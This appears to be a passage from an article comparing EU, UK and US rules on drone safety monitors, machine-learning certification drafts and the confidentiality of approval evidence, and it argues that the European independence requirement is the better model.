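EASA's guidance concentrates on AI that assists people or works with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. It therefore arguably doesn't yet cover a delivery drone that decides within a second whether a yard is clear while its supervisor watches 19 other drones.

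The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing a joint process for developing aviation products that contain machine learning, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It was still a draft when EASA published its proposal. The drafts limit the first edition to models that finish learning before they enter service. A drone company could meet this limit by training its obstacle detector on the ground and installing it as an update, but each retrained version would need new evidence.

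### Independence or good test results?

For comparison, a 2022 FAA proposal on airliner systems in the Federal Register defines a single failure to include any "set of occurrences" that the applicant cannot show to be independent. Two altitude sensors that fail together because of dust would count as one failure unless the applicant could show otherwise. An applicant therefore cannot claim that an accident would take two failures until it has shown that the two are independent.

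| Approach | What the applicant has to show | Must the monitor be independent? |
|---|---|---|
| US exemption | Enough safety for the particular operation | Only if the FAA requires it in that case |
| US durability and reliability testing | Good performance in flight and after probable failures | No, if the drone passes the tests |
| Proposed Part 108 | A declaration that the drone meets accepted standards | Only if those standards require it |
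| EU and UK, low containment | No probable failure takes the drone out of its volume | Not necessarily |
| EU and UK, medium or high containment | No single failure takes the drone beyond the buffer | Yes in effect, but only for containment |
| Airliners | No single failure, including a shared one, causes a catastrophe | Yes, where the safety argument depends on it |

Even the airliner definition leaves out errors, which the same FAA document states may cause failures but "are not considered to be failures". Controls on how engineers write and check software therefore have to catch a mistake in software that both layers share.

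For drones, the European approach is the better model because it bases its independence requirement on the harm a failure could do. However, it applies that requirement only to the risk of a drone flying away, not to the risk of it falling. An authority could extend it by requiring that no single failure, including a false sensor reading, can stop the motors above a certain height. It could reasonably require the American tests as well, since they are good at finding ordinary weaknesses in the complete drone.

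### What stays confidential

An applicant for a US exemption can mark technical documents as confidential, and the FAA then keeps them out of the public file. The public can usually read the request, the decision and the conditions, but not the test reports or operating manuals. US freedom-of-information law also protects trade secrets. European authorities do not routinely publish the design evidence behind an operator's approval either.

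The missing documents would show whether a monitor is independent: a list of the sensors, power supplies and software it shares with the main system, the thresholds at which it intervenes, and its rates of missed failures and false alarms. Operators have some good reasons for secrecy. A competitor could copy the design, and an attacker who knew the exact thresholds could try to stay just below them. But disclosing that the monitor has its own altitude sensor would do little to help either of them.

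The proposed Part 108 could leave less information on record. The FAA now at least receives a case for each operation, but much of the test data would stay with the manufacturer under Part 108 unless the FAA asked for it. Accident investigations would then remain the main way for the public to learn how a monitor works, as they were for the MK30's lidar and the Orca's parachute.
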